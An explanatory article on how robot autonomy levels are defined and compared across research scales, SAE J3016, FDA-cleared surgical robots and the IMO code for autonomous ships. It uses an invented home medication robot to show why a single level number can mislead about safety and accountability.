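# Defining robot autonomy levels for safety and accountability

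## What robot autonomy and responsible robotics mean

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot senses its surroundings, plans and acts towards a task goal without outside control. Researchers and standards bodies usually rank it in levels, from machines that a person steers throughout to machines that do a whole task alone. The level matters for safety because it shows which parts of a task still fall to a person, and for accountability because anyone investigating an accident needs to know who or what was in control at the time. Some robots change level while running, which complicates both safety and accountability. Responsible robotics is the related effort to design, use and dispose of robots in ways that serve the people they affect.

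### Automation and autonomy

The 2012 edition of ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines a robot as a programmable moving mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", meaning that it can perform its tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), the report of a 2023 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, gives two examples of what this definition excludes. A voice assistant is not a robot because it has no moving body, and a 3D printer is not one because, although it moves, it follows its programmed instructions whatever happens around it.

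Automation means that a machine, usually a computer, carries out a function that a person used to carry out, as a printer does. The machine does not have to sense its surroundings. Autonomy requires more. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for machines that can deliberate as well as act on the world.

*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and carry out that plan to reach a particular task goal without external control. Sensing, planning and acting are the basic parts of any task, and a robot may do one of them alone while a person does another. In what Beer and colleagues call batch processing, for instance, the robot and the person both monitor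 the surroundings, the person sets the goal and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out.

Beer and colleagues allow for goals "either given to or created by the robot", so a robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for can still count as highly autonomous. The phrase "without external control" is harder to apply. Careful engineers could disagree about whether pressing a button to approve a route the robot has planned counts as control, because the definition doesn't specify this.

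Autonomy also has an older meaning that applies to people. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, divide human autonomy mainly into self-determination, which is control over one's own actions, choices and identity, and independence from outside forces. Roboticists usually mean only independence, which a robot vacuum cleaner shows when it cleans a room without help. In care settings, the robot's autonomy and the person's are both at issue. Reinmund and colleagues warn that too much or too little robot autonomy can lead to missed medication or cause a person to lose their sense of independence. Writers who say that a care robot "increases autonomy" therefore need to specify whether they mean the robot's or the person's.

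### An invented home-care robot

An invented robot illustrates these distinctions. It works in the home of an older person who takes two doses of medicine a day. When a dose is due, the robot gives a spoken reminder. It can also fetch the medicine box by itself, moving at 0.5 m/s, well under walking pace. A remote operator can drive it over a network connection, and it can stop. Each of these is a mode, meaning a defined division of work between robot and person in force at a given moment.

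| Mode | Who senses | Who plans | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Robot, which reads only a clock | A person, who set the dose times beforehand | Robot, which plays the reminder |
| Fetching | Robot | Robot, which chooses the route | Robot |
| Teleoperation | Operator, through the robot's camera | Operator | Robot's motors, on the operator's commands |
| Stopped | No task in progress | No task in progress | Nobody: the robot stands still |

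Reminding is plain automation because a message plays at a set time, whatever is going on in the room. Fetching is autonomous in Beer and colleagues' sense because the robot has to locate the box, choose a route to it and get round a chair that someone has moved. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. The robot uses the same wheels and may move at the same speed, but someone outside the house does the planning.

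A seller whom a customer asked for this robot's level of autonomy could honestly point to any row of the table.

### Levels of autonomy, and why designers let them vary

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale of how much of a task the robot does and how much a person does. Reinmund and colleagues observe that the well-known scales are based on the assumption that designers choose the level once, before the robot goes into use. With a fixed level, operators can find it hard to step in when the automation fails, and a team of people and robots cannot adapt when its surroundings change.

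Their example is a robot that searches a disaster site with a poor communication network. While the connection holds, a remote operator drives the robot directly, and its level of autonomy is low. If the connection weakens, a robot built only for teleoperation would be stranded, because nobody could tell it where to go. A robot with a second, more autonomous mode can take over the sensing and planning and continue the rescue task until the operator reconnects.

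In this example, the robot's autonomy level rises when the connection fails because the person has dropped out, although the robot is no more capable than before. The level at a given moment therefore describes how the robot and the person are dividing the work, and is poor evidence of how well the robot can do its share. This is a safety concern because the robot is most independent when nobody can correct it.

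Reinmund and colleagues call such an arrangement variable autonomy, meaning that the robot's level of autonomy changes during operation in response to changes in context. They found fairly similar motives among the researchers who build it. Autonomous behaviour reduces the operator's workload, stress and fatigue, and makes up for lapses in situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around the robot and what will happen next. People cope better than robots with complex and uncertain surroundings. Moving control between operator and robot should let each make up for the other's weaknesses.

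*Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* (2020) describes the choice as a compromise between convenience and safety. A fully autonomous robot frees the operator's attention but can get into situations that endanger people or machines, while an operator who controls every task gains safety but may lose efficiency. This assumes that the operator can see well and react in time. The rescue robot's operator cannot, having lost the connection, and the care robot's operator may not be able to if the camera picture arrives a second late. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels half a metre in that second, far enough to hit someone's foot.

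Reinmund and colleagues also describe a medication robot much like the invented one. Some older adults would need only reminders, whereas a person with dementia might need the robot to move around the house and do more of the work, and the same person's needs could grow over the years. These differences are good reasons to build a robot with several levels of autonomy. But a technician who chooses one level for each household and leaves it there has only configured the robot. Under the definition, autonomy is variable only if the level changes while the robot is working, as when the care robot finds a doorway blocked on its way to the box and the operator takes over.

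### Responsible robotics

When control moves between a robot and a person, it raises the question of who should answer for the result. Reinmund and colleagues, including Alan Winfield, approach this question through responsible robotics. They use a definition by Winfield and others, which describes it as the application of responsible innovation to robots from design and manufacture through operation and repair to recycling, seeking "the most benefit to society and the least harm to the environment".

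Much therefore depends on responsible innovation, an approach that tries to align research and its products with society's values and expectations. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main British funder of engineering research, summarises it as four activities: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

Anticipating means working through plausible futures, good and bad, in a structured way, without claiming to predict which will happen. The makers of the care robot might ask what follows if the network fails while the operator is driving, or if the resident comes to rely on the reminders and stops keeping track of doses. Reflecting means questioning motives and assumptions and admitting the limits of what one knows. The makers may have assumed, for example, that an operator will always be free when the robot needs one. Engaging means involving the people the robot affects,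 who Reinmund and colleagues say include family members, friends, care workers and physicians as well as the older adult who uses it. Acting means using the answers to change the product. If a care worker explains that residents often leave bags in the hallway, the makers might have the robot stop there and ask for help.

The activities overlap in practice. Engagement is the least settled, since the people concerned may hold views that no design can reconcile. It is also unclear where the values should come from. A team can start from a published list of ethical principles, but the list may miss what matters in a particular home. The team can also ask the people there, but they may want things they ought not to want. Reinmund and colleagues start from the published lists and use field research to correct them.

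Winfield and colleagues' list of stages has no separate stage for updates, a gap that matters for robots with several modes. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, Moon, Cunha and colleagues' summary of the article that came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, treats updates as a separate phase because somebody has to remain accountable when software or hardware changes after release. A software update could permit the care robot to enter a bedroom that was previously closed to it, which would change the division of work in the home without any manufacturing or repair.

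Reinmund and colleagues distinguish two senses of responsibility, which they take from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand. Backward-looking responsibility concerns past events, which people trace to assign blame or praise. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see that some future state comes about. If the resident misses an evening dose, asking whether the operator, the manufacturer or the care service should answer for it is backward-looking. The duty to make sure that no dose is missed next week is forward-looking, and somebody held it before the robot entered the house.

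Each sense needs different information. A duty about the future depends on anticipating what might happen, and Reinmund and colleagues concede that such a duty is hard to assign when an innovation's effects are so uncertain. To assign blame for the past, an investigator needs a clear account of what happened and what caused it. For a care robot that changes mode, this includes which mode was in force when the dose went missing, how long it had been in force, and who or what had started the change. Without those facts, the investigator cannot tell whether to examine the robot's route planning or the operator's driving.

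Even within the Dagstuhl group, usage differs on whether a robot can bear responsibility. In his seminar talk, Michael Fisher referred both to the responsible development of robots and to "the responsibility that our robots have, especially once they become autonomous". The later article, which he co-wrote, places responsibility with people and declines to attribute accountability to machines. The article's position better fits the backward-looking sense of responsibility, which Van de Poel and Sand tie to being able and willing to account for one's actions and justify them to others. A medicine-fetching robot cannot do this, though it can at most keep the records people use to give an account.

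### Conceptual and operational ambiguity

People use all these terms to mean different things. Reinmund and colleagues, who reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy, describe the field as having "unresolved conceptual and operational ambiguities". Conceptual ambiguity means that authors use several names for one idea, or one name for several ideas. Operational ambiguity means that engineers use the same words for different things they build and measure.

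Kim and colleagues measured how widespread the conceptual kind is. They read 500 research articles from four leading venues in human-robot interaction, all with a form of "autonomy" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 gave it a meaning, but 137 of those only implied it and 98, about one in five of the 500, defined it explicitly. The remaining articles used the word only when summarising other people's work or writing about human autonomy.

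This vagueness can make findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more robot autonomy led to greater trust and another in which it led to less. They suggest both can be right, because the first study seems to have varied how much a person intervened, and the second how sophisticated the robot's mental abilities appeared. They did not test this explanation, but it shows why a claim such as "people trust autonomous robots less" means little unless "autonomous" is defined.

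Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that no framework of autonomy levels has been universally adopted, and that levels designed for one environment may not map clearly onto another. A label such as "Level 3" is ambiguous unless the writer names the framework, as Luckcuck advises.

Even when sources agree on the words for autonomy, it can be unclear how those words apply to a robot in operation. One definition that Luckcuck quotes says a fully autonomous robot performs its task without human intervention while adapting to conditions. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study of assistive robots in a kitchen, the top level is called "full automation", but the user still chooses the food or drink through recorded brain signals before the robot does the rest. Whether that choice is an intervention or only sets the goal depends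 on where one thinks the task begins.

Researchers also interpret the same measurements differently. They often count how many times a robot changed autonomy level, or how long it spent at each. Reinmund and colleagues found that one study treated these figures as a sign of the operator's reliance on the robot, another as a sign of trust, and others as signs of how efficient or effective the interaction was. An operator who rarely takes over may trust the robot, or may have stopped paying attention.

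The care robot's measured autonomy depends on whether we count tasks or time. Suppose the medicine box is 6 m away. The robot fetches it alone for the morning dose, and the operator drives the robot for the evening dose. At 0.5 m/s, the evening round trip takes 24 seconds, excluding the time to pick up the box. The robot was therefore autonomous in half of its fetches. But the operator was in control for only 24 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so a manufacturer could advertise 99.97 per cent autonomous operation. Both figures are correct, but only the first helps someone decide how many operators to employ.

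Some recent papers describe the parts of autonomy separately instead of using a single label. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 review of robots that help people through social contact, examines autonomy function by function, including which sensing and acting abilities designers typically automate. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 article on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and stays accountable. Under that scheme, a report on the care robot's fetching mode would need to include who can stop it halfway down the hall, which the word "autonomous" leaves out.

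## Finding out what a stated level of autonomy means

Most sellers still describe a robot with one label, such as "Level 4" or "highly autonomous". Luckcuck advises naming the scale, but the reader also needs to know what that scale measures. Some scales rank robots by who makes the decisions, and others by which functions the machine performs, how hard the task and surroundings are, or who has to step in when something goes wrong. A robot can be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another, so two honest people can give the same machine very different numbers.

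### Five scales and what they rank

The best-known early scale ranks who decides. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
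3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

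The only change from level 7 to level 9 is that the person finds out less about what the machine does, so a machine that moves from 7 to 9 becomes harder to oversee but no more capable. The scale also applies to only one decision at a time. A robot that picks its own route but waits for permission to enter a bedroom is at level 7 or above for the route and at level 5 for entering the bedroom.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem in the same paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the chosen action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so each system has a profile of four ratings. An air traffic system might gather and sort flight data with no human help but leave every decision to the controller.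 They advise designers to judge a profile first by its effects on the person, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery and surgical training, still lists the four functions in arguing that writers should describe autonomy "by function and level".

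A profile of functions still leaves out how difficult the job is. Hui-Min Huang and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to include this in Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a framework they developed in the 2000s with other American government agencies. Its three axes are mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and the machine's independence from people. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone and one that crosses a crowded market alone are equally independent, but the second copes with a much harder environment. The drawback is that the framework takes a lot of measurement, and its users have to choose the measures for each axis and decide how much each one counts. Merging the three axes into one number also hides the differences they were meant to show.

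Beer and colleagues, whose definition of autonomy rests on sensing, planning and acting, rank how robot and person divide those three. Their ten levels, from lowest to highest, are:

1. Manual: the person does everything.
2. Teleoperation: the person senses and plans, and the robot helps to carry out the action.
3. Assisted teleoperation: the person drives, but the robot may intervene, for example to avoid an obstacle.
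4. Batch processing: the person sets the plan and the robot carries it out.
5. Decision support: both work out plans, the person picks one and the robot carries it out.
6. Shared control with human initiative: the robot does the task, and the person may step in with new goals.
7. Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the task and may ask the person for help.
8. Executive control: the person gives a general goal and the robot does the rest.
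9. Supervisory control: the robot does the whole task while a person watches continuously and can override it.
10. Full autonomy: the robot does the whole task without a person.

The order of levels 8 and 9 is awkward. Supervisory control (level 9) ranks above executive control (level 8) because the robot does more of the planning, but supervisory control also takes more of the person's attention. A care service that moved its robots from level 8 to level 9 might have to hire staff.

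The scale most people have encountered is J3016, which covers road vehicles. SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) first issued it in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features by who does the moment-to-moment driving and who must step in when the system fails or reaches the limits of its operating conditions. Choosing where and when to travel is not part of the driving task.

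| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Limited |
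| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The steps between levels differ in what they change. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 greatly changes the driver's job, because the driver no longer has to watch the road. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 only widens the operating conditions and leaves the division of work the same.

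Three of SAE's rules are easy to miss. First, a level belongs to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 1 on a country road and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. Second, the design determines a person's role, whatever they do, so someone who stops watching the road with Level 1 cruise control on is still the driver. Third, nobody can work out the level by observation alone, because it depends on what the manufacturer intends the system and the user to do. A car that has driven itself faultlessly for a month could still be at Level 2 if its manufacturer expects the driver to supervise.

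Brooke and Visnic write in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* that the main changes to the standard in April 2021 included a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. SAE International's page for the standard lists no later edition. A revision seems likely, however, because ISO has marked the technically equivalent ISO/SAE *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as "to be revised".

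### Scoring the care robot

The table below scores three of the care robot's four modes. It omits the stopped mode because the robot does no task while stopped.

| Scale | Reminding | Fetching | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4: the robot suggests taking the dose | 7, 8 or 9, depending on what the robot reports | 1 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Acquiring and analysing: low. Deciding: none. Implementing: high | High on all four functions | Acquiring: some, through the camera. Analysing and deciding: none. Implementing: low |
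| Huang and colleagues | Mission: simple. Environment: hardly matters. Independence: high | Mission: simple. Environment: moderately hard. Independence: low |
| Beer and colleagues | Nearest to batch processing | Executive control, supervisory control or full autonomy | Teleoperation |
| SAE J3016 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The scales differ most in how they rate reminding. On Huang and colleagues' independence axis, it rates as high as fetching, because the robot plays its message every day without help. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it is only at level 4, because the resident decides whether to take the medicine. It fits Beer and colleagues' scale poorly, because its "batch processing" level assumes that the robot and the person both monitor the surroundings, and here neither does. A seller could therefore advertise a robot as "highly independent" even if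 it only plays a daily message.

Fetching can be scored at three levels on Beer and colleagues' scale. It is executive control if the resident asks for the box and the robot does the rest, supervisory control if an operator watches every trip, and full autonomy if the robot sets off by itself at dose time with nobody watching. The robot is equally able to find its way down the hall in all three cases. They differ in who starts the trip and whether the care service pays someone to watch.

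J3016 does not apply because it covers motor vehicles on roads open to the public. Manufacturers could still use its level numbers, and an assessor should be wary if they do. The maker might call fetching "Level 4" because the robot handles its own failures by stopping. For a car, coming to a stable stop in a suitable place usually lowers the risk of a crash. But a robot that stops in a dark hallway may trip the resident, and it has not delivered the medicine. An assessor who took "Level 4" to mean that the robot fails safely would overlook both the risk of a fall and the missed dose.

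The other scales can also be misread. At level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale the robot always informs the person, but a resident who has taken out her hearing aids will not hear the announcement, so an assessor cannot conclude from the level alone that she knows where the robot is. Teleoperation gets the lowest score in the table for automation and independence, but this does not mean that it needs the least checking, because it is the mode in which a delayed camera picture can cause a collision.

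An assessor given only an autonomy level number should ask the seller which scale and edition it comes from, which operating mode it describes, and which decision or function it ranks. The seller should also say under what conditions the number holds and who has to step in when those conditions no longer hold. If the seller cannot answer, the assessor should treat the number as a marketing claim.

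### Surgical robots

Surgical robotics has adopted a scale of autonomy levels, but people apply it differently. In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels: no autonomy, robot assistance, task autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. The purpose was partly regulatory. According to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017), the levels would make it easier to work out how much scrutiny a robot needs before it operates on people, with more complex designs getting more review and testing.

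Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted this scale and used it to count the robots on the American market. They screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases, covering clearances from 2015 to 2023, and identified 49 different surgical robots.

| Level in Lee and colleagues' scale | Division of work | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
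|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Robot assistance | Surgeon controls every movement; robot steadies or guides | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2: Task autonomy | Robot carries out preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans for the patient, then carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4: High-level autonomy | Robot selects the plan; surgeon approves it and supervises | 0 | None |
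| 5: Full autonomy | Robot plans and operates without needing approval | 0 | None |

The three Level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip operations, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. No newer count seems to have replaced this one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on it, although the count leaves out anything the FDA has cleared since December 2023.

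The meaning of a level number depends on where the scale divides one level from the next. In Yang and colleagues' scale, Level 0 covers devices that the user controls, such as a prosthetic limb. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without any robotic equipment and put teleoperation in Level 1. A robot arm that only copies the surgeon's hand movements can therefore be Level 0 in one article and Level 1 in another. Most surgical robots work under the surgeon's continuous control, so this difference affects the largest group in the count.

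Sources also disagree about higher levels. Lee and colleagues place the bone-milling robot at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on the future of operating rooms, places both robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. They seem to be ranking different things. For Lee and colleagues, a Level 4 robot has to choose the surgical plan itself. *Surgery 4.0* stresses that the robot cuts tissue by itself under supervision, even though the surgeon has already validated the plan. A laser that runs a programmed sequence with settings chosen by the surgeon looks more like Level 2 by Lee and colleagues' definitions.

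Even the names of the levels differ between papers. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, call the third level "supervised autonomy", while Lee and colleagues call it "conditional autonomy". Nagy and Haidegger also describe a finer scheme from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. The scheme divides the work into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Someone comparing two surgical robots would learn more from knowing which of these four tasks each robot performs than from "Level 3", because they could tell whether the robot chose the plan or only carried it out.

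Lee and colleagues rate each robot by its highest capability, whereas SAE rates the feature in use. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the care robot would keep its fetching score even while an operator was driving it. The rule may be reasonable for deciding which tests a product must pass before sale, but it would mislead someone investigating an accident that happened during teleoperation.

The levels are also a poor guide to danger. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure. On their list, the hair-transplant robot is at Level 3 and a robot that helps to steer instruments during heart procedures is at Level 2, though few patients would consider the hair transplant riskier. A regulator who set the amount of testing by level alone would put the effort in the wrong place. The FDA currently treats all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices, and at Levels 2 and 3 the surgeon limits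 risk by deciding which automated actions to allow. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for robots at higher levels.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with a scale of four degrees, which the ship insurer West P&I describes in its guide *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. At Degree 1, automated systems support seafarers who are on board and ready to take control. At Degree 2, people control the ship remotely, with seafarers on board. At Degree 3, people control the ship remotely, with no seafarers on board. At Degree 4, the ship makes decisions and acts by itself.

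This scale combines how much a ship decides for itself with where its crew is. A ship at Degree 3 doesn't need to be any more capable of making decisions than one at Degree 2, because a person ashore controls both. The difference is that a Degree 3 ship has no crew aboard, which matters a great deal for safety because nobody is there to put out a fire by hand.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). Its definitions and its provisions on modes of operation and human oversight do not contain the four degrees of autonomy, although the shipping news site gCaptain reported that the Code "covers" them. Shipping Australia (2026) more accurately describes the Code as covering how individual functions work and who monitors them, instead of placing the whole ship in a degree.

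Under the Code, the applicant identifies for each mode which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or software perform them, who supervises, where those people or systems are, and which other systems and staff take part. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, and the applicant has to describe the criteria and procedure for changing it. This description is much closer to the table of the care robot's modes than to a level. A builder who described the care robot's teleoperation this way would have to state that the operator is outside the house, which "Level 1" on Lee and colleagues' surgical scale would not show.

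The Code defines an autonomous ship as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". But it also covers ships that people steer from shore, so a ship can come under rules for "autonomous" ships while a person makes every navigational decision. The Code defines the word "autonomous" on its own more narrowly, applying it to equipment or processes designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing one, the same four functions Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out. Calling a piece of ship's equipment autonomous therefore does not specify which of the four it performs.

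The Code also requires people to stay in charge. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should be able to understand the systems' output, supervise them and override them. They should always be ready to take over autonomous functions, with enough time and information to do so. A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) confirms that the master does not have to be on board.

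Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from an advanced draft of the Code that requiring constant human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She asks whether a function that people must always oversee can ever be completely autonomous. For a single function, the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the definition concerns what the equipment can do under specified conditions. A collision-avoidance system may well choose a new course without help while an officer ashore watches, and the officer's power to override it does not change how the system made that choice.

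Her objection is stronger when applied to the ship as a whole. Because the people responsible must always be prepared to take over, an owner who follows the Code cannot send a ship to sea with nobody responsible for it. Degree 4 could give the impression that this was allowed. However autonomous the ship's systems are, a safety assessor should expect to find a person with the time and equipment to intervene.

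The Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. The wording and the balance between autonomous functions and human oversight could change before then.

### The dispute over one-dimensional levels

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods reject the idea of ranking autonomy on a single scale. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), they separate two things that people commonly call autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A robot can have plenty of one and little of the other. The care robot might be able to fetch medicine at night but not be allowed to. A robot that is allowed to go anywhere in the house but can't reliably detect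 the stairs is more dangerous, yet a single scale could rate both at the same level of autonomy.

They also dispute the idea that a machine with more autonomy simply replaces human work, because often the work changes instead. When the care robot starts fetching by itself, the operator no longer has to drive it, but somebody has to keep the hallway clear, notice when the box has not arrived, work out why the robot stopped, and take over without having seen what happened beforehand. If the care service has also given the operator ten homes to cover, the job may be harder than driving the robot was. The scales can hide this, since a move from teleoperation to supervisory control is a long way up Beer and colleagues' list but still leaves one person watching one robot.

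Ben Shneiderman objects that levels force a choice between automation and human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he puts them on separate axes and argues that designers can often have a lot of both. His examples include the digital camera, which sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the picture and can see the result at once. The care robot could similarly plan its own route, show it on a screen and let the resident redirect it by voice.

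Giving a resident more say over a robot's movements can lower the robot's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A robot that sets off and announces that it is going is at level 7. If it is changed to show its route and give the resident ten seconds to object, it drops to level 6, even though it navigates just as well. A maker who wanted to advertise a high level would have a reason to leave the feature out.

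Shneiderman's two axes do not remove every trade-off, because some decisions leave no time for a person to take part. He accepts this for airbags, which must inflate too quickly for anyone to approve. The care robot can wait for the resident to approve a route, but it should brake without permission if she steps in front of it. For split-second decisions like this, more human control does mean less automation, and a one-dimensional scale is accurate enough.

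J3016 has attracted similar criticism. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAE calls its levels nominal, meaning that they only name categories, while nearly everyone reads the numbers as a ranking. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2+", which SAE does not define, to suggest that a system is close to Level 3. Specialists can misapply the definitions too. The same paper lists lane-keeping assistance as a Level 1 feature, but J3016 excludes it because it intervenes only briefly. A similarly named feature that steers continuously to keep the car centred in its lane does count as Level 1.

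They propose separating what the system can do, and where, from what the person must do. Experts would get the detailed categories, while the public would get a few plainly named modes, such as assisted driving and supervised automation. The proposal fits what happens on ships and in surgery, but the direct evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from one three-hour workshop with seven experts based in Europe, supplemented by owner's manuals and media coverage. They concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce. An earlier study they cite tested other names for SAE's levels and found no ideal wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

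The case for keeping levels is that people need some way to talk to each other before they get to the details. SAE says its scale clarifies what the driver has to do, helps lawmakers say which vehicles a rule covers, and saves time. It also says the levels are descriptive and technical, and impose no requirements. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the new edition of J3016, the committee says the standard should work like a constitution, fixing the basic terms and leaving other groups to write more specific definitions that agree with them.

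In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that J3016 helped the industry to learn. At first it gave engineers common technical terms. Later editions covered the human roles more fully, and then fleet operations and remote assistance centres. On this account, the early versions were useful despite their omissions because they gave people a shared text to correct. SAE published the report, so it is hardly independent, but Eley and colleagues acknowledge a continuing struggle to fit in hybrid ideas of driving automation, which are close to the arrangements that Bradshaw and colleagues think levels describe badly.

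The workshop findings suggest how levels and details can be used together. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues report that carmakers use the levels to set broad goals for a new model, then switch to naming specific features once development begins. Policymakers make a similar switch when they move from explaining automation to drafting rules. Neither group tries to specify a vehicle by its level number. The count of surgical robots also supports using levels, since Lee and colleagues could not have summarised 49 different robots without some set of categories, however debatable the boundaries.

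A level can still serve as a heading, though Bradshaw and colleagues are right that it is a bad measure of progress and a bad basis for design. J3016 works as well as it does because it covers one kind of task and a committee maintains its definitions. A home robot that reminds, fetches and takes orders from a distant operator has several tasks, so a level has to be stated for each mode. The care robot's seller could write "fetching: executive control, on Beer and colleagues' scale", and then state which rooms the robot may enter, whether anyone is watching, and who will bring the medicine if it stops.

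## Choosing one vocabulary for autonomy that changes during use

A level for each mode is enough to describe the care robot while it stays in one mode. Describing how it switches between modes requires more terms, and researchers use those terms in conflicting ways. An engineer who reads that a robot has "adjustable autonomy" cannot tell whether the operator, the robot, or both can change the mode.

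### How the 2024 review selected its papers

Reinmund and colleagues tried to sort out this vocabulary in their review of variable autonomy. They chose a "developmental" review, which aims to build a shared concept from earlier work rather than count everything published. In January 2022 they searched four databases for English-language journal and conference papers from 2010 to 2021, which gave 294 results. They found another 438 by checking reference lists and looking for papers that cited influential early work, for a total of 732.

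They then removed duplicates and read titles and abstracts, keeping 154 primary research papers that discussed a design for variable autonomy in physical robots. They cut these to 67 by prioritizing well-regarded journals and conferences and frequently cited papers. After reading the 67 in full, they kept 42, dropping those that were irrelevant, shorter than four pages, only extended abstracts, or superseded by a later paper from the same authors.

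Cutting the set from 154 papers to 67 limits what the review's counts can show. The 87 excluded papers had passed the relevance check and may use other terms. Reinmund and colleagues say they did not aim to be exhaustive and that their descriptive figures should not be read as properties of the whole field.

Their search words also affected which terms they found. They searched for "autonomy" after the words variable, adjustable, adaptive, dynamic, flexible or sliding, so a paper that used just the term "shared control" could have entered the review only through the reference lists. They also excluded research that did not cover design and implementation, which may have removed studies based on interviews or observation. The most common settings were search and rescue, with 13 papers, and the military, with nine, neither of which is much like a home with a resident, visitors and a remote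 operator.

### Six terms and their conflicting definitions

Of the 42 papers, 30 explicitly define their concept. The six terms they use, from most to least common, are adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy.

Some authors call a robot's autonomy adjustable or adaptable when a person changes it, and adaptive when the robot does. Reinmund and colleagues take a 2011 paper by Valero-Gomez and others as representative. It defines autonomy as adjustable when "the operator has initiative over the autonomy level", and as adaptive when the level "is adjusted depending on the task and context".

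These two definitions overlap. Adjustable autonomy is defined by who makes the change, while adaptive autonomy is defined by what the change depends on, regardless of who makes it. If the care robot's operator sees a bag in the hallway and takes over, both terms fit because the operator initiates the change in response to the context.

Other authors ignore the distinction. Lewis and others (2013) call autonomy adjustable when robots change their own level to suit the situation, which is close to what Valero-Gomez and others call adaptive. Roehr and Shi (2010) write of "sliding autonomy also known as adaptive/adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative control", treating all four terms as synonyms.

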